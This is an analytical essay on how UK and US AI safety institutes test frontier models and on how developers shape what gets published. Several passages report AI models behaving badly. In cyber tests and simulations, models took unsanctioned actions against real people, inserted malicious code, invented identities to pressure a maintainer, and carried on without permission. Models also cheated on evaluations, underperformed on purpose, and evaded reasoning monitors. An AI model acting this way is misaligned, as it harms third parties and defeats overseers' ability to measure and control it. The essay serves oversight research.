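Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations on 23 July 2026 for a different reason. It was reviewing security tests in which its models had acted against real computer systems. The UK institute reported some unauthorised actions of this kind in its own tests of Mythos 5. Ticong writes that Anthropic paused "some" external cyber evaluations and tightened containment and monitoring.

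It is unclear whether the halt covered government testers. Anthropic took these steps in a review that included the UK institute's findings, so the halt may have affected government tests. But ITPro traced several of the summer's incidents, at Anthropic and elsewhere, to mistakes by Irregular, a private testing firm, so Anthropic may have been responding mainly to problems with its contractors.

Even if the halt did cover the UK institute, it would be a poor explanation for what happened with Mythos 5.1. The halt applied to cyber tests, but the institute also tests for biological and chemical misuse, and Anthropic was advertising this model's abilities in the life sciences. The halt also doesn't explain why American organisations got the model and the British didn't. The White House's reported reason, securing American computer systems, is an argument for delaying cyber tests abroad, but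 it doesn't explain why biological tests, such as checking whether the model could help a novice in a laboratory, have to wait just as long.

### What a withheld model says about danger

Withholding a model from testers is evidence that it is dangerous only if developers and governments withhold dangerous models more often than harmless ones. Whether they do depends on who withheld the model and why.

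If the US government holds back every new frontier model until it has reviewed it, observers can learn almost nothing about Mythos 5.1 in particular from the delay. They would learn only that the government considers the model to be at the frontier, which was already clear from Anthropic's announcement. The export controls in June were more informative because officials were reacting to a problem with specific models. But that problem was a jailbreak, which shows that the safeguards are weak, not how much the underlying model could help an attacker. Officials would presumably have been less concerned, though, if they had thought the model could help very little.

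Of the reasons for withholding a model, security problems during testing are the most closely linked to how dangerous the model is. A model that is good at breaking into computers is more likely to escape a badly contained test, which gives the developer a reason to stop testing it. The most capable models would then be the first to lack results. The link is weaker if all testing stops, because that also interrupts tests of models that nobody was worried about.

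A developer's motives are harder to judge. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public within weeks, according to Minval Politika, and a company in that position may not want a government institute to publish an alarming result. That motive would make withholding the model a bad sign. But Anthropic might equally have regarded version 5.1 as a modest update that didn't need another round of outside testing, which would be mildly reassuring.

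Anthropic's own figures give a little support to the milder reading. Ticong reports that in one of the company's simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5, the older and apparently worse-behaved model, which the institute had been allowed to test. Anthropic chose the measure itself and warned that the simulation does not predict real-world behaviour. The figures also measure only what the model does when it works on its own, not how much it would help a malicious person giving it instructions.

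Of the reasons a model might be withheld, timing probably has the least to do with how dangerous the model is. If a company finishes a model late and has already fixed the launch date, the testers lose days regardless of what the model can do. Timing and danger may be weakly connected, because a company hurries more when it has a breakthrough and a competitor close behind, but nothing public about Gemini 2.5 Pro shows that this happened.

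The UK institute most likely lacked access to Mythos 5.1 because of American policy, so the missing test should barely change anyone's estimate of the model's uplift. Someone who knew that Anthropic had skipped the test but not about the White House request might reasonably have been more alarmed. How much a missing test should change an estimate depends on why it is missing.

The UK institute could in principle partly make up for the missing test by testing Fable 5.1 as an ordinary customer, since it is on general sale and shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.1. If novices got real help from Fable 5.1, they would very likely get at least as much from Mythos 5.1, which blocks less. If they got no help, the institute would learn little about Mythos 5.1.

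The US government may have reviewed a model that the UK institute hasn't tested, but nobody has to publish the results. The public could read the UK institute's findings on Mythos within a week of the model's announcement in the spring, but has had to rely mostly on Anthropic's own account of Mythos 5.1.

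## What can be tested in the time and with the model supplied?

The UK institute plans several weeks for its deepest tests. In one 2025 case where the date of access is public, it had at most eight days. Testers who run short of time have to drop slow methods, including uplift studies. The results also depend on which version of the model the developer supplies and how much computing power the testers use.

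### Three tiers of testing

In October 2024 the AI Security Institute described three tiers of testing. Light tests run automatically and take a few days, or one to two weeks including checking and writing up the results. The institute has little confidence that these tests show the most a model can do. Standard tests take one to two weeks. Staff tailor prompts and tools to the model, examine individual successes and failures, and do some expert red teaming. Elevated tests take several weeks and include full expert red teaming and perhaps an uplift study.

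A worrying result in one tier triggers the next, so a model that goes through all three takes 31 days to test, not counting the final report: three days of light tests, one week of standard tests and three weeks of elevated tests. The institute could start the slow tests before the quick results are in, but it would then spend weeks of experts' time on some models that didn't need it. It also has many models to test. According to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), it assessed 30 between 2023 and 2025, or about one every three and a half weeks. The institute called the tiers a work in progress and its "ideal end state", so a published result doesn't imply that a model went through all three.

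To save time, the institute does as much as it can before the model arrives. Staff write, review and approve the experiments, along with a draft report that includes the kind of headline claims they expect to make. Once they have access, they adjust the prompts and tools to the model and run the tests. This works well for dangers somebody has already thought of. But if the model shows an unexpected ability, staff have to design a new test during the access period. Preparation also helps less with uplift studies, because participants can't start the task until the model arrives.

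### How long testers have had

Developers and institutes rarely publish how many days testers had with a model. In its statement in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the UK institute reported receiving an early snapshot of the model on 22 September 2025. Anthropic published the card before the end of that month, so the institute had at most eight days to test that snapshot. Anthropic acknowledged that the institute and Apollo Research, a nonprofit that also tested the model, had sent their findings "on fairly short notice", and the institute called its own work preliminary. The institute was studying how the model behaves in situations such as learning that a newer model will replace it, and its statement does not cover biological or cyber misuse. The institute may have had other versions at other times, so the eight-day limit applies only to this work.

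At the other extreme, the UK institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse for months, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025). The work began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, with meetings about once a week. The testers sent more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, OpenAI strengthened its defences, and the testers tried again. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a similar arrangement with both institutes, with daily contact at critical times. Both companies concluded that sustained work finds problems that a single pre-launch test would miss.

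These long collaborations were mainly about safeguards, though, so they do not show that the institutions had months to measure how much the underlying models could help a novice.

The US institute's work on ChatGPT Agent shows how extra time can reverse a result. Its staff used early access to learn how the system worked, then tested it more thoroughly after release. They found two security flaws and at first thought that attackers could not exploit them. After further analysis, they built an attack that worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

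The length of most other access periods is unknown. For their joint tests in 2024, the two institutes said only that they had access for a "limited period". The UK institute's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview does not state when it received the model.

Testers could have more than the 30 days allowed by the US executive order of June 2026 if a developer let them keep the model while trusted partners were using it. The limit is more workable for cyber tests, the order's subject, than it would be for biology, because software agents can run day and night, while a biological uplift study has to wait for people to finish their work.

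| Tier | Stated duration | Possible in 8 days? | Possible in 30 days? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | A few days, or 1–2 weeks with checks and reporting | Yes, though the report might be late | Yes |
| Standard | 1–2 weeks | Only at the short end | Yes |
| Elevated | Several weeks | No | Only if it starts almost at once |

### The test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The joint US and UK test of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in October 2024, is unusually well documented. US AISI and UK AISI, as they were then called, tested the model's safeguards and its abilities in biology, cyber, and software and AI development. Each institute ran its own tests, and they compared methods and interpretations.

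Staff began with trial runs on a "development set" of tasks and read the results for problems that might be holding the model back. They then adjusted the prompts and the testing environment, ran the full set of tests, reviewed the results, fixed a small number of bugs in the tasks and prepared their report. Testers need a separate development set because tuning prompts on the tasks they later score would make the model look better than it is.

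In many of the tests, the model worked as an agent. It received a description of the task and a list of software tools, and proposed a command. The testers' software ran the command in a closed environment and returned the output, and the cycle repeated until the model succeeded or reached its limit. The agent designs were deliberately simple, and a determined user could spend weeks improving them.

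The institutes warned that real users would probably get better performance from the model and bypass its safeguards more thoroughly than the testers had. They also spent far less on each task than it would cost to have a person do it, so an attacker with more money could let the model work for longer or make more attempts. Both points suggest that the scores understate the model's ability, but the institutes did not estimate by how much. They recommended longer tests with more resources and planned further work after release.

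Comparisons with other models could instead have overstated Claude's lead, because the institutes tuned their agents mainly for the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then used the same agents with two OpenAI models. They tuned the agents this way to avoid missing a real jump in dangerous ability.

### Unfinished models

Developers often give testers a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training, and may release a later one to the public. The copy of OpenAI's o1 model that US AISI and UK AISI tested in late 2024 had trouble using tools and formatting its output. According to their *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, staff adapted their agents to help it recover from errors, but a version better optimised for tools might still have scored higher.

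The o1 scores are therefore hard to interpret. On the US institute's 40 cyber challenges, o1 solved 45%, against 35% for the best comparison model. On the UK institute's apprentice-level challenges, o1 solved 36%, against 46% for the best comparison model. The results may differ because the two sets of tasks favoured different models, because of chance, or because of the faults in the copy. The institutes judged o1 largely on par with the comparison models and made no claim about any other version of it.

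Even a snapshot without obvious faults may be weak in the area being tested. When Anthropic tested several snapshots of Claude Sonnet 4.5, some did better on chemical and biological tests and others on cyber tests. Anthropic used the highest score from any snapshot in each area, a sensible precaution that an institute with a single snapshot cannot take. Anthropic reported no significant differences between the snapshots it had shared and the final model on the dimensions that it or the outside testers had studied. This is somewhat reassuring, but it comes from the developer and doesn't cover abilities that nobody compared.

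Testers can get more time by testing an earlier "proxy" model that closely resembles the one the developer plans to release. The UK institute was considering this in 2024, but said it did not yet know how to define "sufficiently similar". The earlier testers get the proxy, the more the developer may change the model before launch.

### Safeguards, reasoning and further training

To find out what a model can do, the UK institute wants a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. It also wants the version customers will get and the ability to turn individual safeguards on and off. OpenAI and Anthropic have supplied helpful-only versions. Anthropic gave the US and UK institutes a range of set-ups, from no protection to full protection, and let them see the scores its filters gave each exchange.

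OpenAI let the UK institute read the reasoning of its safety monitors and turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts. This kind of access makes weaknesses easier to find, so the number found exaggerates how easily an outsider could succeed. Towards the end of the work in 2025, the testers needed sophisticated techniques to defeat the safeguards completely, and they set off many warnings while doing so. The institute thought a real attacker would probably have been banned before finishing. A report that didn't mention that the bans were turned off would make the product look less secure than it was.

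Testers also benefit from seeing a model's reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. From a wrong answer alone, they can't tell whether the model lacked the knowledge, misunderstood the format or deliberately did badly. The UK institute found that a snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 commented on being in a test 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4. Apollo Research found that the snapshot sometimes underperformed when it had clues that a high score would lead to "unlearning", training that removes an ability. That matters for misuse tests because developers might well want to remove dangerous abilities.

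Testers can't rule out deliberate underperformance just because they find nothing suspicious in a model's reasoning. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to underperform without being caught, the model could evade the monitors that read its reasoning, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Astra's reasoning was also less revealing than its predecessor's. Both this test and Apollo's gave the model a reason to hide its ability, so they don't show that models commonly do so in misuse tests.

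Fine-tuning, or training a model further, is another way to draw out its abilities. In 2024, the UK institute listed fine-tuning access among the things testers need. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentions providing it in their September 2025 accounts, although they may have done so. Without it, testers have to rely on prompts, tools and computing power, and may underestimate what someone who stole the model could do after training it on specialist material. An ordinary customer without fine-tuning access could not do that training. Fine-tuning also takes time, because staff have to prepare the data, train the model and repeat the tests, and if it works, they have a more dangerous model to protect.

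### Keeping the model and the tests secure

Deeper access increases the damage a leak could do. Hurel and colleagues distinguish black-box access, where testers can only send queries and read the outputs, from white-box access, where they can inspect the model's internal values, design and training data. Grey-box access falls between the two and lets testers inspect some of the internals. The access that OpenAI and Anthropic described in 2025 goes well beyond what a customer gets, but neither company mentioned handing over a model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy.

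After workshops and consultations with 39 experts, Hurel and colleagues concluded that the security risks of outside testing were poorly mapped. Developers therefore restrict access, and testers go without information they need. Hurel and colleagues propose, among other remedies, giving testers only the access that a task requires and ending it after a set time. Google, itself a developer, supported the project, which dealt with private and independent testers rather than government regulators. The trade-off between security and access still applies to the two institutes, because a stolen model is equally dangerous whoever lost it. A strict time limit reduces the chance of theft, but it does so by cutting into the weeks that a thorough test needs.

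The UK institute tells only named groups of staff about each test and uses code names for the main developers and for each pre-release exercise. It also wants guarantees that developers will not log its tests, because they could train later models on the questions. But it must give developers enough detail to trust the findings and fix the problems.

Security precautions may take up more of the testing time as models become more dangerous. During internal development of Astra and similar models, OpenAI introduced stricter isolation and encrypted the checkpoints. It did not say how this affected government testers, but similar precautions outside the company would probably make tests slower to set up.

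### Claude Mythos Preview, twice

In spring 2026 the UK institute tested two versions of Claude Mythos Preview on the same cyber ranges, practice networks on which a model attempts a complete attack. One of them, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network. A complete attack on it takes 32 steps, and the institute estimated that a person would need 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April, reports that the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. No earlier model had completed it, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

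Mythos Preview could not complete the other range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system. The institute warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because the model got stuck in the office-computing part of the range.

A month later, results from a newer checkpoint supported the warning. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the model completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. AISI had received this checkpoint after its report on the pre-release test. By May, the April results were out of date as a description of Mythos Preview, though the product name had not changed.

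The computing budget also limited the tests. Models read and write text in tokens, which are short pieces of words, so a limit on tokens restricts how long a model can keep working. The institute allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on the ranges, and in April the model was still making progress when it reached that limit. The institute expected a larger budget to produce better results.

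For a set of shorter cyber tasks, the institute allows only 2.5 million tokens, a fortieth as much. It keeps the limit low so that it can compare models over time, and acknowledges that this understates what they can do. Mythos Preview still completed the six longest tasks on every attempt. Without the limit, models succeed so often that the institute can't calculate how long a task has to be before they start to fail.

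A small token budget also hides differences between models. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes the institute's chart for "The Last Ones", which shows older models such as GPT-4o levelling off early while the newest ones improve steeply beyond 1 million tokens. Testers who stopped every model at 1 million tokens would miss most of the newer models' advantage. An institute that keeps last year's budget to save time may underestimate this year's models by more than it underestimated last year's.

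The ranges are also easier than many real targets because they have no active defenders and setting off alarms carries no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Giving the model more tokens would not settle this, but AISI plans to build ranges with defences.

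### What ten attempts can show

With only ten attempts in each batch, the rise from 3 to 6 successes on "The Last Ones" could be luck. If a model's true success rate on a range is 45%, two batches of ten will differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The first success on "Cooling Tower" makes a real improvement more likely, but the size of the improvement is very uncertain. For three successes in ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 7% to 65%.

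Failures are easier to misread. Suppose that a model succeeds at some task 10% of the time and that each attempt is independent. The chance that it fails ten times in a row is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

So in about one test out of three, the institute would record no successes for a model that can do the task. To find the highest success rate that zero out of ten leaves plausible, statisticians look for the rate p at which ten straight failures would happen only 5% of the time:

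(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.26.

If a model fails all ten attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as about 26%. The testers would need 29 failures in a row to bring that limit below 10%, and 299 to bring it below 1%. At 100 million tokens per attempt, 29 attempts could use 2.9 billion tokens and 299 could use nearly 30 billion.

A 10% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly, since ten attempts give about a 65% chance of at least one success. The joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet therefore scored some tasks with Pass@N, which counts a task as solved if any of N attempts succeeds. This measure suits tasks where a user can easily check the result and start again. Against a well-defended network, the first failed attempt might alert the defenders, so the success rate for a single attempt would matter more.

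More attempts also don't show how the model would do on other networks. The UK institute had two ranges in May 2026, and only six of its shorter cyber tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. A model might fail all of them because of a quirk they share, or succeed because they happen to suit it. To find out, the institute would need more tasks, which it can build only before the testing window opens.

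Expert red teaming has the smallest samples, since the UK institute usually tries each scenario only once. By the same calculation, one failed attempt, with no other evidence, would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 95%. Experts also learn from the details of the conversation, so their judgement can be better than this figure suggests. They may notice that the model failed because of one small mistake. If a published summary mentions only the failure, readers can't tell how close the model came to succeeding.

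## Who reads the draft before publication, and what can they change?

Both institutes have shown developers results before publishing them. Neither appears to have published rules on how much control developers have over the text at that stage, and "review" can mean anything from receiving a courtesy copy to holding a veto.

### Five powers

Suppose that an institute has drafted one sentence: 15% of novices completed a laboratory task with a new model, against 10% with a web browser. (The numbers are again invented.) The developer might have any of five powers over it:

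- Seeing the result early. The sentence stays as it is, but the developer can fix its product or prepare a reply before anyone else reads it.
- Correcting facts. The developer might point out that half the novices had an older version of the model by mistake. This improves the sentence, as long as the institute decides which corrections to accept.
- Removing confidential or hazardous detail. The developer might ask the institute to leave out which version the novices used or which task they attempted. The figures survive, but readers no longer know what they apply to.
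- Delaying publication. The sentence appears unchanged six months later, when most customers have moved to a newer model.
- Approving or vetoing publication. The sentence appears only if the developer agrees.

These powers overlap in practice. A developer that decides for itself what counts as confidential can remove the substance of a finding without formally vetoing it, and a developer with a right of approval and no deadline can delay publication indefinitely. Even an unused veto can limit what is published, if staff leave out whatever they expect the developer to refuse.

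### What the institutes have disclosed

The clearest statement is in the 2024 report on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in which US AISI and UK AISI wrote that they had shared their initial findings with Anthropic before the model's release. This shows that Anthropic had early sight of both institutes' results, but not that it had any of the other four powers or even read the report. Anthropic released the model on 22 October 2024, and the institutes announced their results on 19 November, according to the index of AISI's *Blog*. Anthropic might or might not have seen a full draft and commented on it in those four weeks.

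Testers also share results early so that developers can fix weaknesses, and would do so even if developers had no say over the text.

The Sonnet report also leaves out the UK institute's biology findings. The US institute published its biology results, while the UK institute was "not publishing its findings in this domain at this time". The institutes gave no reason. Anthropic evidently didn't block every biology result, because the report includes the American ones, but those came from a public set of multiple-choice questions, and the British tests may have been more sensitive. It seems more likely that the British government's own clearance process held the findings back.

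Later British publications contain even less about review. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models from Anthropic and OpenAI would sabotage research on AI safety. The researchers found no sabotage, but two of the Anthropic models often refused to help with the research. They specify that they could read the full reasoning of the Anthropic models but not that of GPT-5. They do not mention whether either company read a draft.

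AISI's *Incident Report*, from August 2026, also does not say whether GitHub, Anthropic or OpenAI saw a draft. It concerns tests in which models acted against real people and organisations on the internet. Before publishing, AISI did notify GitHub, the software platform the models had used, about the malicious activity. It also said it was continuing to work with Anthropic and OpenAI on the investigation. According to Ticong, Anthropic said around the time of its next launch that a review of AISI's transcripts was still pending, so AISI had presumably handed over the raw records by then.

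The evidence that developers can correct factual errors and have secrets removed is indirect. A developer that sees results early can presumably point out mistakes. The US institute would have to take some care with secrets even if its agreements didn't require it, because the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority.

Another rule may apply if the 2026 agreements are cooperative research and development agreements, a common form of contract between federal laboratories and companies. By law, a laboratory may protect some results of such joint work from disclosure for up to five years. The rule covers results that would have counted as trade secrets or confidential business information if the company had supplied them. Five years is long enough to make a finding useless to anyone assessing the risks of a current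 model. The laboratory decides whether to protect the results, and the rule does not by itself give the company a veto over publication.

If an outsider used freedom-of-information law to ask for successive drafts and the developer's comments to compare them, officials could probably withhold most of that material. The US law exempts confidential commercial information and internal deliberations, and the British law has exemptions for commercial interests and for information that the government received in confidence.

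The table compares the two institutes with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and discloses its terms.

| Power | US institute | UK institute | METR's work with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing results early | Documented | Documented | Documented |
| Correcting facts | Inferred | Inferred | Documented |
| Removing confidential detail | Inferred, partly from trade-secrets law | Inferred | Documented, with one known use |
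| Delaying publication | Unknown | Unknown | Inferred, since OpenAI must approve first |
| Approving or vetoing | Unknown | Unknown | Documented for conclusions that rest on non-public information |

### What OpenAI requires of private testers

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts with outside testers. Testers may use their work for noncommercial research and publication, but only if they first submit the text to OpenAI for "review and approval in writing". OpenAI says it reviews for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The excerpts contain no deadline for its response. They also make the agreement's terms confidential, which helps explain why outsiders knew so little about them before OpenAI chose to publish some.

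One excerpt lifts the confidentiality duty for research on the version of a model that OpenAI has made generally available, but expressly not for results from any other version. Misuse testers measure what a model can do by using helpful-only versions that are never made generally available, so OpenAI still controls those results after the launch. Under the same excerpt, the duty ends after two years, except for trade secrets.

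These clauses may not bind either institute. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative and lists its work with the two institutes separately from the assessments it is describing. A government might also have refused such terms. But the excerpts do show what terms OpenAI asks for when it can write the contract.

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors and says payment never depends on the results. METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, though companies including OpenAI and Anthropic give it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *Featured Research*. METR was still subject to the approval requirement despite declining payment.

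METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its June 2026 post evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol. The two had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential information and would not be approving conclusions about safety. METR says it changed no conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

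METR's November 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows what such a conclusion might look like. METR wanted an upper limit on how capable OpenAI's models might become at software tasks within about six months. It measured capability by the length of task, in time a skilled person would need, that a model could complete half the time. Its own pessimistic projection was 13 hours and 25 minutes. METR chose a more cautious limit of 20 hours, and wrote that confidential information from OpenAI had made it more confident that the limit was justified. METR relied on that limit when it judged the risk of an AI takeover from such models to be very low.

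In this case the secret information was reassuring. If it had been alarming, OpenAI could have stopped METR from publishing a conclusion based on it. METR gives no sign that this has happened, but readers who see only reassuring conclusions can't rule it out.

METR has disclosed one substantial edit it made at OpenAI's request. In 2025 it reviewed how OpenAI had tested whether someone could retrain gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download, for biological or cyber misuse. METR recommended, among other things, that OpenAI state clear criteria for classifying a model's capability as "High", but OpenAI published none. In its draft discussion of this response, METR referred to differences between OpenAI's published paper and an earlier version. OpenAI asked METR to remove the reference because it considers pre-release drafts confidential, and METR did so (METR, 2025).

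METR says that the edit left its conclusions unchanged, and there is no reason to doubt this. But readers lost a comparison of the two drafts that would have helped them judge what the company did after outsiders criticised it. They know about the loss only because METR added a footnote. In the same footnote, METR says that its August 2025 report on GPT-5 went through a similar review, also without changes to its conclusions.

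OpenAI's right of approval has not kept criticism out of METR's reports. METR wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected rate of cheating than any public model it had tested with the same standard set-up. The cheating made the main result almost impossible to interpret. When METR counted cheating as failure, it estimated that the model could complete tasks of about 11 hours half the time. The estimate rose to 71 hours when METR excluded those attempts, and to more than 270 when it counted them as successes. METR refused to endorse any of these figures as a robust measurement, and OpenAI allowed it to publish that refusal.

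Anthropic's February 2026 risk report rated the danger from automated research as very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim, even though Anthropic had supplied some of the evidence privately. METR (2026) then published both the original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences between them. The institutes could do the same with their own drafts, or print developers' objections beside the findings, as the Government Accountability Office has done.

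### When the developer writes the summary

Some of the institutes' results reach the public through the developer, which summarises them in a blog post or in its system card, the document it publishes about a new model. Because the developer writes the summary, it needs no contractual right to change the text. It decides which results to mention, how prominently, and what to put next to them. The institute might get to read the summary first, but there are no public rules on this either.

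Developers use this freedom in different ways. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic printed a statement in the UK AISI's own words. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, published in September 2025, is a few short paragraphs long, contains no findings, and directs readers to posts by Anthropic and OpenAI instead. Outsiders can read OpenAI's summary but can't check it against the detailed reports that AISI sent the company.

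The gpt-oss review is a rare case in which a developer's summary can be compared with the evaluator's. OpenAI indicated that it had adopted 9 of METR's 17 recommendations. By METR's count, it had implemented 8. The difference may be the recommendation on criteria for "High" capability, which METR classed as partly addressed. OpenAI's count is defensible, but someone who read only that count would not learn that this recommendation was one of the six METR considered most urgent.

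A developer can also mention an institute without reporting any test by it. In its summary for Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic (2026) names the two institutes only as co-creators, with the security company Gray Swan, of a benchmark for "prompt injection", in which someone hides instructions in an email or web page for the model to follow. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 7.1% of the time, down from 83.2% for the previous Haiku model. Anthropic presents this result as one of its own safety evaluations, but a hurried reader could still conclude that two governments had tested Haiku 5.5 and found it secure. The benchmark also doesn't measure whether the model would help somebody make a weapon.

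Socket, which sells security software, reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 left out independent findings about the model's bad behaviour, which appeared in the system card. The card described outside tests in which Astra attempted simulated attacks on the people who maintain open-source software and created fake identities. It sometimes asked for permission and then carried on without getting it. The outside tester was probably the UK institute, since Forkast attributes very similar results to it.

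AISI published its account on 28 September, 25 days after the system card. Its headline mentioned the attacks, and it reported that Astra made them more often than previous OpenAI models. OpenAI had written that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Both statements may be true, because OpenAI was describing its alignment evaluations as a whole and AISI was describing one kind of scenario. But someone who read only OpenAI's version would think the model's behaviour had improved, while AISI's headline alone would suggest it had got worse.

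The reason for the 25 days is not public. OpenAI may have been reviewing the draft, the government may have been clearing it, or the staff may still have been writing it. Whatever the cause, readers had only OpenAI's account during the launch, when interest was highest.

A developer can also edit a system card after publishing it. The change log in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows that the company revised the alignment section six days after publication. Among other changes, OpenAI made the card more cautious by adding that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in every setting.

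### Publication rights in clinical trials

Drug companies have long sponsored trials of their own products, so medicine offers better evidence on what outsiders can see of publication rights. *Constraints on Publication Rights in Industry-Initiated Clinical Trials* (Gøtzsche et al., 2006) examined 44 company-initiated trials that Danish ethics committees approved in 1994 and 1995. It compared the trials' protocols, which are internal plans, with the articles the researchers later published.

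Of the 44 protocols, 40 (91%) limited the researchers' right to publish. In 22 (50%), the sponsor owned the data, had to approve the manuscript, or both. None of the published articles mentioned any of these limits.

The most relevant result here is that none of the articles disclosed the sponsor's power to block publication, which it had in up to half of the trials. Similarly, if an institute's report does not mention developer review, that does not show the developer had no power over the report.

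The analogy has limits. Gøtzsche and colleagues counted the rights sponsors had on paper, and their figures do not show how often sponsors used them to suppress a result. Companies also initiated those trials, while governments employ the institutes' staff and decide what to test. An institute should therefore be harder to pressure than a researcher on a company's trial, although it still needs the AI company to give it access to the next model.

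### Unfavourable findings that the UK institute published

Developers either cannot veto every unwelcome result or do not always do so. In July 2026, the UK institute reported that every model it had tested tried to cheat at least some of the time in its cyber evaluations, meaning that the model took an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action to achieve the task's goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol as 12.6%. METR had criticised the same model for the same fault a month earlier. OpenAI had a right of approval over METR's post, and its rights over the institute's are unknown, but the criticism appeared in both.

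The incident AISI disclosed in August was more embarrassing. On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The institute had been testing seven models on a cyber challenge, with internet access and with the developers' cyber filters turned off. In 10 of the 122 runs, a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, a model tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

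AISI named the models and published enough detail for readers to work out something worse than the headline figure. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's two actions came from a single run, so the other nine runs must have been Mythos 5's. Mythos 5 made 43 of the 122 runs and Sol made 35, which gives

Mythos 5: 9 / 43 ≈ 21%

GPT-5.6 Sol: 1 / 35 ≈ 3%

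The overall rate of 10 in 122, about 8%, understates how often Mythos 5 did this, because it includes five models that never did. But Mythos 5's own rate of 21% is a poor guide to how it would behave elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages and instructions that later agents found and used. AISI also admitted that it had misconfigured some prompts, which made the challenge appear impossible to solve without going out of scope.

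This disclosure is weaker evidence against suppression than it may seem. GitHub and at least one maintainer had already seen the activity, so it might well have become public anyway. OpenAI and Anthropic had also recently reported incidents of their own. A company would have gained little by blocking the institute's report, and would have badly damaged its reputation if anyone had found out.

The Astra finding is a better test, because the attacks took place in a simulation, where no outsider could have noticed them. AISI published its unfavourable comparison of Astra with older OpenAI models while OpenAI was selling the model. But OpenAI's system card had already described such behaviour, so the company had less to gain by blocking AISI's post.

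These three publications make it very unlikely that developers veto everything unfavourable that the UK institute finds. But readers cannot tell from them how often developers block or trim a finding. The public would see three unfavourable findings if the institute drafted three and published them all, or if it drafted six and developers blocked half. Estimating the share that developers blocked would require the number of drafts, which the institute does not publish. Readers also cannot see cuts within a published report, and would not have known about METR's deleted comparison without the footnote.

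The three findings also all come from cyber tests or simulated attacks, and concern what models do when working on their own. None measures how much a model helps a novice with biology or chemistry, where a developer or a government would have more reason to remove hazardous detail. All three are British, so they are not evidence about the American institute's arrangements.

A developer can also retaliate for a report by withholding its next model. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 only weeks after the incident report. No public evidence connects the two, and American policy is the more likely cause. Staff at the institute could still notice the timing and write more cautiously about the next Anthropic model, but there is little sign of this so far. On 23 October, less than two weeks after the reports that British access to new American models was returning, AISI published another analysis of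 why Mythos 5 had pursued the attack.

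## When does the government itself hold a finding back?

In June 2026, White House officials reportedly told the US institute to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. The Wall Street Journal first reported this on 9 June, and Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* carries the full text. According to people familiar with the matter, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials wanted publication to stop while the government implemented the president's June order on AI. The institute would continue to test models and work with other agencies.

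Developers don't appear to have asked for the halt. OpenAI had been telling officials that the institute was important and should keep its powers.

The administration has not publicly explained the decision. When the Journal asked about it, White House spokeswoman Liz Huston said that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and that Cairncross was doing excellent work. In the remarks quoted, she neither denied the halt nor gave a reason for it. The Journal linked the decision to growing national security concerns, which is plausible because Cairncross had pushed for security to count for more in evaluating models. But its sources also described a turf war. Some officials thought Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over testing, and complained that the order gave a new group work the institute was already doing.

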